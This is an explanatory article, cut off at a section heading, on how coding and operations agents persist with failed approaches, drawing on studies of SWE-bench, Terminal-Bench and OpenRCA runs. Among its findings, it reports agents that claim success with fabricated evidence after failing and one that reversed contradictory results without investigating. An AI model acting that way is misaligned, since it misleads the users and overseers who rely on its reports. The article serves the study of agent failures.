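# Persistence on failed approaches by coding and operations agents

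## What does it mean for an agent to persist on a failed approach?

Coding agents and operations agents use a language model to do technical work on a computer. Coding agents repair or extend software, while operations agents look for the fault behind an outage in a running service. Both issue a command, read the output and choose the next command. An agent persists on a failed approach when it continues with an action, plan or explanation after the available output has given good reason to drop it. Researchers find such runs by reading agents' logs, where an agent may repeatedly issue the same failing command or make a series of careful repairs to a part of the program that already works.

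### How the agents work

The language model only produces text. A program around it, called the scaffold, tells the model which tools are available, runs the command the model writes and adds the result to the model's next input. Each turn of this cycle is a step, which contains some reasoning, one action and the tool output. Tool output is whatever the environment returns, such as an error message, a test result or a table of memory readings. The ordered record of all the steps on one task is the trajectory. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "terminal agent" for an agent that works mainly through terminal commands and their text output.

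The scaffold can considerably affect how well an agent performs. The one in *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) shows the model at most 100 lines of a file at a time, discards any edit that contains a syntax error, and shortens all but the five most recent tool outputs to a single line each. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of a set of 300 repair tasks with this scaffold and 11% with a plain Linux command line. Because the scaffold shortens older outputs, an agent may no longer see the full text of an error from ten steps earlier.

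Scaffolds set limits too. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and when a run exceeded that, the scaffold submitted whatever edits existed. Other scaffolds cap the number of steps. The more of its budget or steps an agent uses on a failed approach, the less it has left for anything else.

An operations agent runs the same cycle to diagnose faults in a system. A fault in one component shows up as symptoms in others, so the agent has to work back from the symptoms to the original fault and the component where it began, which engineers call root cause analysis. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits this work between a controller model, which decides what to examine, and an executor model, which writes and runs the code to examine it. In one case, the agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to identify the component that caused a failure in a bank's system within a given half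 hour. It first flagged unusually high readings across the system and discarded isolated spikes. It then followed the paths of requests through the remaining components, read the logs of a server named Tomcat01 and correctly named that server as the origin. It also blamed packet loss when the recorded cause was network latency, but the question had asked only for the component.

### The test beds

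Researchers take much of their evidence from three public collections of tasks, or benchmarks.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems that users reported to 12 Python projects on GitHub. The agent receives the report and the whole codebase and must produce a set of edits. The edits count as correct if the project's tests then pass, including at least one that failed before the original developers' fix. The project page also lists SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers confirmed to be solvable.

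Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of command-line work, such as compiling code, configuring systems and training models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a reference solution and a test suite. The score depends only on the final state of the environment. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks.

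OpenRCA consists of 335 recorded failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 GB of telemetry (monitoring data). The telemetry includes metrics (series of readings such as processor load), logs (messages with a time stamp) and traces (the paths of single requests through the components). Each question asks the agent for the faulty component, the time the failure began, the reason, or some combination of these, and the agent scores only if every requested element is right. The failures are recordings, so the agent's actions cannot affect them.

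### Three forms

Persistence can take the form of repeating an action. In this invented fragment, an agent tries to install a version of a library that does not exist:

```
step 14  pip install examplelib==9.9   -> ERROR: no matching distribution found
step 15  pip install examplelib==9.9   -> ERROR: no matching distribution found
step 16  pip install examplelib==9.9   -> ERROR: no matching distribution found
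```

A stretch like this, in which the agent repeats the same action or short cycle of actions without progress, is a loop. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. An agent running on the small model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid, with one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It searched three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time.

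In wrong-cause repair the actions differ and the diagnosis stays put. Suppose that an invoice program adds up to zero because it fails to read the prices, and that the agent has settled on dates as the trouble:

```
step 20  edit dates.py: accept two-digit years  -> test_invoice: total 0.00, expected 41.50
step 23  edit dates.py: ignore the time zone    -> test_invoice: total 0.00, expected 41.50
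step 27  edit dates.py: add a second format     -> test_invoice: total 0.00, expected 41.50
```

Each edit would be worth trying if dates were the problem. The agent never repeats a command exactly, and someone who read only the edits might think it was working diligently.

The remaining form is ignored evidence: output that contradicts the agent's belief and changes neither its reasoning nor its next action. ("Belief" need mean no more than an assumption that the written reasoning states and the commands rely on.) An operations log might run as follows:

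```
step 6  reasoning: db-01 has probably run out of memory
        query memory on db-01, 09:00-09:30  -> 31% used, steady
step 7  reasoning: memory exhaustion on db-01 confirmed; find what filled it
        query largest tables on db-01       -> orders 4.1 GB, users 0.9 GB
```

This differs from wrong-cause repair in how the agent responds to failure. In the invoice case, the agent makes a new edit after each failed test but keeps the same diagnosis, whereas here it changes nothing in response to the failure.

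Real logs mix these forms of persistence. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a Terminal-Bench run in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared directory. It put `sudo`, the program that grants administrator rights, in front of the command and got an error saying that no such program existed. It concluded that it lacked permission, although it had administrator rights throughout. In the second step, it tried to create the directory without `sudo` and, on the same line, a user group with `sudo`. It got the same error. The second command would run only if the first succeeded, so the error was a sign that the directory now existed. The agent wrote that it could not create the directory and moved the work elsewhere. In the fourth step, it said it would try without `sudo` but, in the printed log, repeated the third step's command, including `sudo`. The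 run ended with a well-configured directory in the wrong place, the administrator's home folder.

How much two attempts must differ to count as different approaches is partly a matter of choice. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes an agent on Qwen 3.6 27B whose file-search function broke midway through a task and began returning empty results. The agent kept trying new search patterns, reasoning that the file might have a numeric suffix and still assuming that the function worked. Under the instructions for evaluating coding agents in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), small changes to the argument or target within the same ineffective strategy do not count as correction, and continuing to use the same tool is not necessarily a fault. This rule seems right to methodical readers of logs, but it is hard to automate because software can compare commands far more easily than strategies.

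The words "available output" in the definition also exclude some long mistakes. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5 failed to enter the right directory at step 2, saw no error, and built a whole website in the wrong place before a command failed at step 23. For most of those steps the agent had no contrary output to disregard, so its fault was failing to check. Persistence would begin if it carried on in the same way after step 23.

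### When is a retry justified?

A better sign of persistence on a failed approach than repetition alone is the lack of any reason in the trajectory to expect a different result this time, or to learn something from the same one. Repetition alone is weak evidence because a programmer who reruns a test after every edit also issues the same command repeatedly.

When a download times out, a second attempt is sensible even if the agent has changed nothing, because the network may have recovered. A tenth attempt is not sensible, because each failure makes it less likely that the fault is temporary. Suppose the fault is equally likely to be temporary or permanent, and that an attempt succeeds half the time if the fault is temporary. After *k* failures, the probability that the fault is temporary is 1/(1 + 2^*k*), and the next attempt succeeds with half that probability, which is about 17% after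 one failure and 1.5% after five. The assumed odds are arbitrary, but the chance of success would also fall with each failure under other odds. Pausing between attempts helps because it gives conditions time to change. The kind of error also matters, since a timeout suggests a temporary fault, whereas a rejected password will still be wrong in a minute.

An agent that repeatedly checks a slow build and gets the same "in progress" status is not persisting on a failed approach, because the build advances between checks. Continued polling becomes persistence on a failed approach if the build process has died and the agent has output showing that.

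With a test after an edit, the agent has made the change itself. Even an identical failure is informative here, because it shows that the edit did not help. The same command is futile if the agent has edited nothing since the last run, and nearly so if it has edited only a file that the test never loads. (Tests that pass and fail at random are an exception, and belong with the flaky network.)

The principle applies to ideas as well as commands. An agent might suspect the database, rule it out, and later return to it. If it returns because it found a log full of refused database connections, it is following the evidence. If it returns because it has run out of other ideas, its original reason for ruling out the database still holds.

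To count as a new approach, an attempt has to change something that affects the result. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household, where the task was to put a cool tomato in a microwave. Jev, a model that picks actions without writing out any reasoning, had put an uncooled tomato inside. It then examined the microwave, opened it, saw the tomato, closed it and examined it again. Each action in that cycle changed something or reported a recent change, but the cycle ended where it began, and Jev on its own continued to the limit of 100 steps. Yu and colleagues therefore compare the action together with the observed state, and they exclude the step number and the growing history from that state because those change even in a loop.

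Chen and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a step is a repeat only if the same call with the same arguments returned the same output earlier in the run. This rule fits the server grid well. Among the harder cases above, though, it would also count the second timeout, the unchanged build status and the test that fails identically after a real edit, so a count of exact repeats can include some that are justified.

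### Changing the means, and giving up

Agents often need to keep trying after an error. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, and an agent that stopped at its first error would have failed those tasks. Persistence becomes a fault when the agent sticks with an approach that has failed. The agent with the nonexistent library version could keep pursuing its goal by listing the versions that do exist or by doing without the library.

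Agents also make the opposite error of giving up too early. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests general tool use rather than coding, contains only solvable tasks, and the prompt says so. GPT-5.4 still explicitly gave up in 77.3% of one class of failed runs. It often recognised that its current approach was no longer useful, which a persistent agent fails to do, but then abandoned the goal as well. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that some models abandon a task after a temporary tool error, when one more attempt might have been enough. A remedy that only makes agents quicker to stop could therefore reduce persistence on failed approaches but cause agents to give up too early more often.

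An agent can hold on to an explanation too firmly and also give up its search too soon. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on OpenRCA and found agents that treated the first anomaly they found as the cause and did not look further upstream.

### What it costs

In coding, persisting on a failed approach immediately wastes steps and money. Chen and colleagues compared runs of Qwen3-8B with and without loops, on tasks that need many tool calls and with a scaffold that summarised the older history. Runs with loops took 10.5 more actions on average and produced 11,000 more tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). Harder tasks may explain some of that gap, since they could cause both loops and longer runs. Zhao and colleagues studied what failed runs did after lock-in, the step after which they observed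 no correct recovery. Runs that mainly repaired the wrong problem or repeated the same approach made up 39% of the failures and used 68% of the steps spent after lock-in. The models date from 2025. No scaffold could have saved all of those steps, because lock-in is visible only in hindsight.

Kim and colleagues put the cost of their 1,675 OpenRCA runs at $1,394, or only about 83 cents per run, and the runs averaged about 22 minutes. In operations, that time matters more than the cost of the run, because the company loses revenue for as long as an outage lasts, and an engineer waiting for the agent's diagnosis has to wait while the agent repeats itself.

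On a live system, an agent with permission to act on its diagnosis may restart a healthy database or undo a good release, a risk that OpenRCA cannot measure. An agent that persists with a wrong diagnosis may do so several times. Xu and colleagues warn against using their agent in production without a comprehensive safety assessment. A reviewer can usually still reject a coding agent's mistaken edits, but a restarted database has already dropped its connections.

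## Do coding agents repeat actions that have already failed?

Coding agents do repeat failed actions, sometimes until they run out of money or steps. The measured rate varies greatly between models and depends on what a researcher counts as the same action. The clearest cases come from file editing, because a program can check each attempt and reject it immediately.

### Failed edits

In the SWE-agent scaffold, an agent edits a file by giving a start line, an end line and the new text for those lines. Language models often make small mistakes in these edits, such as indenting a line too far, which in Python can stop the whole file from running. Yang and colleagues report that the agent then often edited the same few lines again and again, usually because one of its own edits had introduced a syntax error.

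The scaffold's edit checker runs a linter, a program that looks for errors in code without executing it, on every edit and discards faulty ones. After a rejection, the scaffold shows the agent the error and the affected lines before and after the change, then asks it to try again. This keeps broken edits from piling up in the file, and the agent learns of the mistake at once instead of several steps later, when a test crashes. With the same edit command but no checker, GPT-4 Turbo's score on the 300 repair tasks fell from 18% to 15%. Six runs of the full set-up scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so the checker probably helped.

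Having a linter reject faulty edits did not stop agents from failing repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo attempted all 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, and the linter rejected at least one edit in 1,185 of those runs (51.7%). Those 1,185 runs had a median of three rejected edits and a maximum of 33. Rejected edits also occurred in 113 of the 286 successful runs, or about 40% (the paper prints 31.5%, which does not match its own counts). One successful run had 26.

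An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of ending in an accepted edit. After the linter rejected one edit, the chance fell to 57.2%, and it kept falling with further rejections. Easy edits go through on the first try, so the edits that have already failed once are mostly difficult. The drop therefore doesn't show that a rejection made the agent worse at editing.

The length of the failed streaks is better evidence of persistence. Across all tasks, the agent ended 810 streaks of rejected edits with an accepted one, after 2.2 rejections on average. It ended another 555 streaks by doing something other than editing, after 5.6 rejections on average. The agent received an error message after each rejection, and five or six is a lot before trying something else. Yang and colleagues count all 555 streaks as unsuccessful recoveries, which is a little harsh, because stopping to reread the file may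 be the agent's best option.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 248 unsuccessful runs into nine categories to see how many failures came from such streaks. For each run, GPT-4o received the log, the agent's edits and the correct edits. It put 23.4%, about 58 runs, under "Failed Edit Recovery", which the researchers define as a loop in which the agent keeps making failing edits and never recovers. Another 52% went to the categories for fixes that did not work or were too narrow. These shares are rough, because the researchers checked GPT-4o against their own labels on only 15 runs, where it agreed with them on 87%. Each run also received only one category, so a run with both a wrong diagnosis and an edit loop could have been counted under either.

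Yang and colleagues also took the most common sequences of one to four actions and counted what the agent did next. After four edits in a row, it typically made another edit, and after four scrolls down a file, it typically scrolled again. The researchers list both patterns as common failure modes, but their analysis uses only the names of the actions, and four edits in a row may be four different and correct changes. In the successful runs, three consecutive edits was the most common pattern at steps 9 to 11, with 18 occurrences. Scrolling is also an ordinary way to read a long file in this scaffold.

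Some repetition came from the tools' design. In one version of the scaffold, the agent saw search results one at a time and used a command to see the next. Agents tended to repeat that command until they had seen every match, which could use up the whole budget. GPT-4 Turbo solved 12% of the tasks with this tool, fewer than the 15.7% it solved with no special search tool. The standard scaffold avoids the problem by listing all the matches at once.

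### Long streaks of one command

A year later, several of the same researchers were part of a team that compared how much two models repeated themselves over whole runs (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-smith*). The team created SWE-agent-LM-32B by training an open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder Instruct with 32 billion parameters, on 5,016 runs in which an agent had repaired a bug. Most of those runs came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested SWE-agent-LM-32B on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 75 steps or $2 per task. It solved 40.2%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.2% with the same scaffold.

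More than 25% of the trained model's trajectories contained a streak of at least ten repetitive actions, compared with under 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To find these streaks, the researchers reduced each action to a base command. They removed any settings at the front, kept only the last command where the agent had chained several together, and dropped the arguments. They then looked for the longest unbroken sequence of identical base commands. In this invented fragment, the right-hand column shows what the count would see:

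```
step 8   view pricing.py, lines 1-100      -> view
step 9   view pricing.py, lines 101-200    -> view
step 10  view orders.py, lines 1-100       -> view
step 11  cd /repo && python reproduce.py   -> python
```

Steps 8 to 10 form a streak of three, although the agent read something new each time. The method also misses some real loops. An agent that alternated between the same bad edit and the same failing test would never produce a streak longer than one.

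File views made up 73% of the longest streaks. The trained model tended to page through files instead of searching for the name it needed. That may be a poor way to find a bug, but a file view normally returns the lines the agent asked for. Much of the repetition that *SWE-smith* counts is therefore aimless reading rather than retries of failed commands.

The scaffold may have encouraged this. The trained model saw only its five most recent tool outputs, so after ten views in a row it could no longer see what the first five had shown. Yang and colleagues describe this limit only for the trained model, so differences between the models may not fully explain its gap with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

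A streak of length 10 was associated with an 89% probability of failure, compared with the trained model's overall failure rate of about 60%. Yang and colleagues attribute this largely to the model continuing to issue similar commands until it reached the cost or step limit. Such limits ended 53% of its failed runs, often before it had changed any source code. When the model ended a run itself, it succeeded 60% of the time, close to the 63% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

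Those last two figures suggest that much of the gap between the models came from how often they got stuck. However, the tasks the trained model finished by itself were probably easier, and suppressing the repetition did not improve the resolve rate.

### What agents do with the last result

Determining whether an agent made any use of the output it had just received requires reading the logs, because command names don't show this. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) read 120 trajectories, with 2,822 steps in total, for *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*. They drew 40 at random from each of three agents, and about ten of each 40 were successful runs.

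The agents work in quite different ways:

- **RepairAgent** fixes bugs from Defects4J, a collection of faults in Java programs. It tests every fix it proposes and keeps going until it finds one that works or reaches 40 steps.
- **OpenHands** is a general-purpose coding agent with a limit of 100 steps. It often writes a test that reproduces the bug before it attempts a repair.
- **AutoCodeRover** searches for the relevant code, proposes a fix and stops without testing it. Its runs averaged six steps.

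OpenHands and AutoCodeRover worked on the same 300 SWE-bench tasks that Yang and colleagues had used to compare versions of their scaffold.

Bouzenia and Pradel developed their labels as they read, to describe how an action follows from the previous action, how it follows from the previous result, and how the agent's reasoning connects to both. They labelled about 14,000 such pairs. An action counts as a repetition if the agent takes it again with the same parameters and no new effect, such as rerunning a test on unchanged code. A result has "no influence" if it makes little or no difference to the next action, as when an agent gets new search results but proposes a fix that uses none of them.

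| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs | Results with no influence on the next action, successful runs | Results with no influence on the next action, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 7.3% | 21.7% | 27.2% |

These figures are shares of consecutive pairs of actions, whereas *SWE-smith* reports shares of runs. RepairAgent's successful runs averaged 22 steps and its failed runs 40, so a typical success contained about one repeated action and a typical failure about four. About 35 steps in a typical failed run were therefore not exact repeats.

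OpenHands rarely repeated an action exactly, even in failed runs, where repeats made up 1.3% of actions. At that rate, many failed runs must have contained no repeats at all. Failed runs differed more from successful ones in how the agent reasoned about results. In failed runs, 7.4% of results had no influence on the agent's next thought, compared with 2.8% in successful runs.

AutoCodeRover's zero for successful runs is weak evidence, because ten short runs contain only about 40 pairs of actions. Its high share of results with no influence, even in successful runs, probably reflects its fixed order of work. An agent that moves from searching to fixing at a set point will sometimes ignore what it found and still write a correct fix.

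RepairAgent's figures also come from an old model, GPT-3.5, which Bouzenia and Pradel note often makes trivial mistakes. While working on the bug Compress_13, RepairAgent reported at step 5 that its fix had passed all tests. It then tried to refine the fix but submitted an empty one, and at step 6 it wrote that the previous fixes had not worked. It already had the correct patch, but the run continued to step 38. In failed runs, RepairAgent often repeated that the last fix had failed and it needed a new one, without working out why the fix had failed.

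Agents can also get out of a repetitive phase without help. In one OpenHands run on the web framework Django, the agent spent six steps reading code around a single class. At step 7, it started reproducing the reported problem, then moved on to testing and fixing.

### Runs of fixes without exploration

To find patterns that a search for exact repeats would miss, Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions into eight categories, including exploring files, searching, generating a fix, running tests and explaining the problem. They then moved a window of four actions along each trajectory, recording the sequence of categories at each step, to compare the most frequent sequences in successful and failed runs.

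In RepairAgent's successful runs, attempted fixes alternated with exploration or explanation, and no single sequence dominated. Its failed runs often contained four attempted fixes in a row. RepairAgent tests each fix, so the agent had a new test result after every attempt, but it still proposed the next fix without reading more code.

Failed OpenHands runs had more long stretches of exploring and searching, or of only fixing and testing, than successful runs did. OpenHands and AutoCodeRover also sometimes produced several fixes in a row without testing any of them, which is a failure to check the fixes rather than a case of ignoring evidence.

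The categories do not distinguish four consecutive fixes that try different ideas from four versions of one bad idea. Repeated searching is also ambiguous. Bouzenia and Pradel found it in all three agents and observed that some searches followed one that had found nothing, while others followed one whose results the agent had not used. Searching again under another name is reasonable when the earlier search found nothing, but wasteful when the agent has not used the results it already has.

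The study has only about ten successful runs per agent, which limits what it can show about any one agent, especially for behaviour as rare as OpenHands' repetition. The agents also used different models, so the differences between them could come from the model or the scaffold. Bouzenia and Pradel claim only that repetition is associated with failure.

### Exact repeats in newer models

Chen and colleagues count looping runs in more recent models, where a run is looping if it contains even one exact repeat (the same call, arguments and output). Most of their runs used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves by calling supplied functions. The server grid described earlier is one of these tasks. The tasks have no large codebase to search or repair, so they only loosely resemble everyday coding work.

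Qwen3-8B looped in 29% of its CodeGym runs when it had its full history. When the scaffold summarised older steps to save space, the share rose to 57%. With the same summarising, Qwen3-14B looped in 43% of runs and Qwen3-32B in 38.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, looped in 34% of runs with its full history and in 47% of the runs where the scaffold wrote a summary.

A run counted as a loop if it contained even one repeated call, but looping runs usually contained several. Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 repeated calls under summarising. Chen and colleagues also tested an agent on Terminal-Bench, which is closer to real command-line work. Before they trained it to avoid loops, the agent made an average of 16.6 unproductive duplicate calls per task.

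Chen and colleagues compared runs with and without loops for six models, and runs with loops failed more often in all six. The gap was modest for Qwen3-8B, which failed in 85% of runs with a loop and 68% of runs without one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the figures were 48% and 12%. A loop was therefore a much more useful warning of failure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, since Qwen3-8B usually failed even without one.

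The latest models still differ in how much they repeat themselves. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tests twelve models as agents operating scientific software, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The two Qwen models repeated between 21% and 25% of their replies on average, and no other model repeated more than 9%. The agents were not repairing code, and the figures don't measure how often they repeated failed actions, because a repeated reply may be a valid second key press. The figures do indicate that only some current models repeat themselves heavily.

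No study described here counts exact repeats by a leading 2026 model repairing a real codebase. The closest figure is from *SWE-smith*, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it dates from 2025 and counts actions as repeats even when their arguments differ.

### What repetition does and does not show

Few of these counts strictly measure repeated failure. The rejected edits in SWE-agent do, since a linter had found an error in each one, but the file views in *SWE-smith* had usually succeeded. An exact repeat in CodeGym may return an error or a correct answer that the agent already had. In the server grid example, it returned a correct answer. The repeated call wasted a step, but the mistake to fix was that the agent had not marked the server.

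An agent that repeats a step can still complete its task. In Yu and colleagues' simulated household tasks, Jev completed 14 of the 44 tasks in which it had repeated a step. A high loop rate also doesn't show which model is weaker. With summarised histories, Qwen3.5-9B looped in 55% of its CodeGym runs and Qwen3-8B in 57%, but Qwen3.5-9B, the newer model, solved 50% of the tasks and Qwen3-8B only 25%. Qwen3.5-9B also took more steps per task, which gave it more chances to repeat a call.

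An agent can clearly be persisting with a failed approach even if it never repeats an action. Zhao and colleagues found that failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. Counting repeats misses a mistake that the agent makes only once. It also misses repeated attempts to fix the wrong cause, because each fix is a new command.

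## What happens after a coding agent misjudges the cause of a problem?

An agent that has misjudged a problem usually keeps working, and it often takes more steps after the mistake than before it. Zhao and colleagues had people read the logs of 1,184 failed runs and mark when each stage of the failure occurred. In 24% of those runs, the agent spent most of its steps after lock-in trying to fix the wrong problem.

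### Dating a failure

The study covers seven models from 2025, each run on Terminal-Bench tasks in three scaffolds. Three are closed (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4), and four have open weights (DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Kimi K2 Instruct and Qwen3 Coder 480B). The scaffolds are OpenHands, MiniSWE (a lightweight relative of SWE-agent) and Terminus2, which comes with Terminal-Bench.

About 71% of the runs came from an earlier public collection, and the researchers produced the rest under the same settings. To compare all 21 pairings of model and scaffold on the same tasks, they kept 89 of the benchmark's 240. That left 1,794 complete runs, of which 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. The best pairing, GPT-5 in OpenHands, solved 45% of its tasks, and the weakest, Gemini 2.5 Pro in MiniSWE, solved 19%.

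The researchers left out runs that timed out or broke off. Stuck agents seem more likely than others to run out of time, so the sample may lack some of the longest cases of persistence.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, with supporting evidence. Two people then reviewed the whole run, decided every label and settled disagreements by discussion. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 for the cause of the failure and at least 0.94 for its timing. That is very high for such a difficult judgement, perhaps partly because both people started from the same draft.

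The annotators marked three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure, judged from the whole run, and it need not be the agent's first mistake. Its median position was step 7. Lock-in is the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery, and its median was about step 12. The first observable sign is the earliest output that exposes the failure, such as an error message. In the runs that had one, its median was about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

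Although these medians are five steps apart, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a run was only one step. In 39% of failed runs, both fell on the same step, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

### Two logged cases

In the website case described earlier, GPT-5 had to find a Git repository (a folder whose history the program Git records) and build a site inside it. At step 2, it ran a single command to search for the repository and move there, and the command printed nothing. The search had probably found no match. In that case `dirname`, the program that works out the folder's name, returns a dot, which stands for the current folder, so the command would have left the agent where it was without showing an error. The agent took the lack of output to mean that it was inside the repository.

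At step 6, the agent ran Git commands to check the current branch and create a new one. The printed log again shows no output, and the annotators marked this step as the point of lock-in. The first error came at step 23, when the agent tried to commit the finished pages and failed because the folder was not in a Git repository.

The closest thing to an earlier warning was the lack of output at step 6, since Git normally prints a confirmation or an error when someone creates a branch. One command to print the current folder would have exposed the mistake.

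In the `sudo` case, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook a missing program for a lack of permission. Evidence against this diagnosis appeared almost immediately. The error at step 2 implied that the shared directory existed, and the error at step 3 implied that a directory in the system's temporary folder did too. The agent then wrote that it could not create directories in either place.

The agent's final check also contradicted the belief. The agent listed the access rules of the directory it had created in its home folder, and the output showed that the directory's owner was root, the administrator account.

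### What led to the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues gave each failed run one cause, according to what triggered its decisive error:

| Cause | What the agent did or faced | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | Lacked knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| Specification neglect | Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
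| Capability limitation | Chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment blocker | Met an obstacle outside its control | 8.8% |
| Output misreading | Misinterpreted command output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal | Continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Premature action | Acted before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | | 0.6% |

The researchers call an error "epistemic" if the agent could have avoided it with information already available. This group includes false premises, neglected specifications, misread output, ignored signals and premature actions. It makes up 57.9% of the total and is the largest group in every pairing of model and scaffold, ranging from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2.

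"Available" here includes facts that the agent could have looked up but did not, and requirements in the task's instructions. The 57.9% is therefore much larger than the share of runs in which an agent went wrong by ignoring output it had already received. False premises matter for persistence mainly because everything the agent does next can make sense if the premise is true, so the agent has little reason to go back and check it.

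### What the agents did after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. To describe the others, the researchers labelled each run by the activity that took up most of its remaining steps and by whether the agent recognised that something had gone wrong. This gave five patterns:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median further steps |
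|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Keeps repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up immediately | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Agents used the most steps in total on repairs aimed at the wrong cause, partly because these were more common than repeating the same approach. The typical case also lasted longer, at 21 steps compared with 17.

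Runs that repeated the same approach were longer on average than runs of wrong-cause repair, even though their median was shorter. Repetitive runs made up 15% of all runs but took 29% of the steps, about 1.9 times their proportional share. Wrong-cause repair made up 24% of runs and took 39% of the steps, about 1.6 times its share. A minority of extremely long repetitive runs would produce this pattern.

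Misdirected repair typically lasts longer, plausibly because a failed repair does not clearly refute the diagnosis behind it. In the earlier invoice example, an agent that believes dates are the problem can explain each failed test by supposing that it has not yet found the right date format. Each new edit is reasonable under that belief. An agent that repeats itself has no new idea to test, and it or the scaffold can notice the repetition more easily.

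Under the study's definition, agents making the wrong repairs recognised that something was wrong and repeatedly tried to fix it, but misdiagnosed the cause. Telling such an agent that it has failed would give it little new information.

The two behaviours can be hard to tell apart. "Repeating the same approach" means continuing with essentially the same strategy, even if the commands differ in their details. Annotators therefore had to decide when a changed command amounted to a new repair.

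Some agents hid the failure instead. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success based on made-up evidence, and in 15% this was its main behaviour after lock-in. Most of this fabrication (84%) began at or after lock-in. A user who read only the final message of such a run would not learn about the earlier failed attempts.

### Did the agents ignore the evidence?

Zhao and colleagues report that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal, while only 37% of failed runs did so before lock-in. These figures describe a different moment in a run from the finding that ignored signals caused only 4.1% of decisive errors, so the results need not conflict.

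The cause label covers what led the agent into its decisive error, at a median of step 7. The response rate also covers what the agent did about later error messages. An agent can start with an unchecked assumption, which counts as a false premise, and later disregard output that contradicts it, as happened in the `sudo` run. The researchers classify that run as a false premise, and because each run has only one cause, the evidence the agent later ignored isn't counted in the 4.1%.

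The percentages also have different bases. The 4.1% is a share of all failed runs, while the 92% is presumably a share of the successful runs that received an error signal. It cannot be a share of all successful runs, because only 74% of them received one. 92% of that group would be 68% of all successful runs, which is close to the 71% that recovered from at least one error.

The contrast between 92% and 37% probably exaggerates how differently the agents treated evidence. Successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents had the whole run to respond. Agents in failed runs had only until lock-in, which often came before any signal. In the website run, for instance, lock-in came at step 6 and the first error at step 23. Successful runs are also more likely to include a response, because an agent that meets a serious error usually has to deal with it to succeed.

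More direct evidence comes from runs in which the agent writes down a contradiction and then carries on. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for this pattern in 44 runs of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 flag any run in which the agent explicitly acknowledged a conflict and then took an action that did not resolve it.

In one flagged run, the agent had to recover missing database records from a write-ahead log, a file where a database stores recent changes. It wrote at steps 15, 25, 31 and 37 that the file did not exist. At step 37, it added that it had searched thoroughly and could work with the five records it had. At step 38, it ran another integrity check on the same database, and the run failed.

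An agent can also alter a result that contradicts what it knows without investigating why the result occurred. In another flagged run, the agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influenced which others, knowing that nothing influenced the variable U. Its analysis returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent noted the contradiction, then wrote code to reverse those arrows without checking whether the analysis had gone wrong.

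Of the 16 flagged runs, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the 28 others (46%). In a repeat with the model Gemma4-31B, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers never compared the flags with human labels, and a simple count of words such as "but" and "however" separated failures from successes about as well as the flags did. The examples show that agents sometimes continue despite contrary evidence they have stated themselves, but the study is too small to reliably estimate how often this happens.

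In the failed runs, the first flag came at a median of 84% of the way through. Acknowledged contradictions may therefore often come after a run has already gone wrong, which would fit the finding that ignored signals caused a low share of decisive errors.

### Finding the right code and still failing

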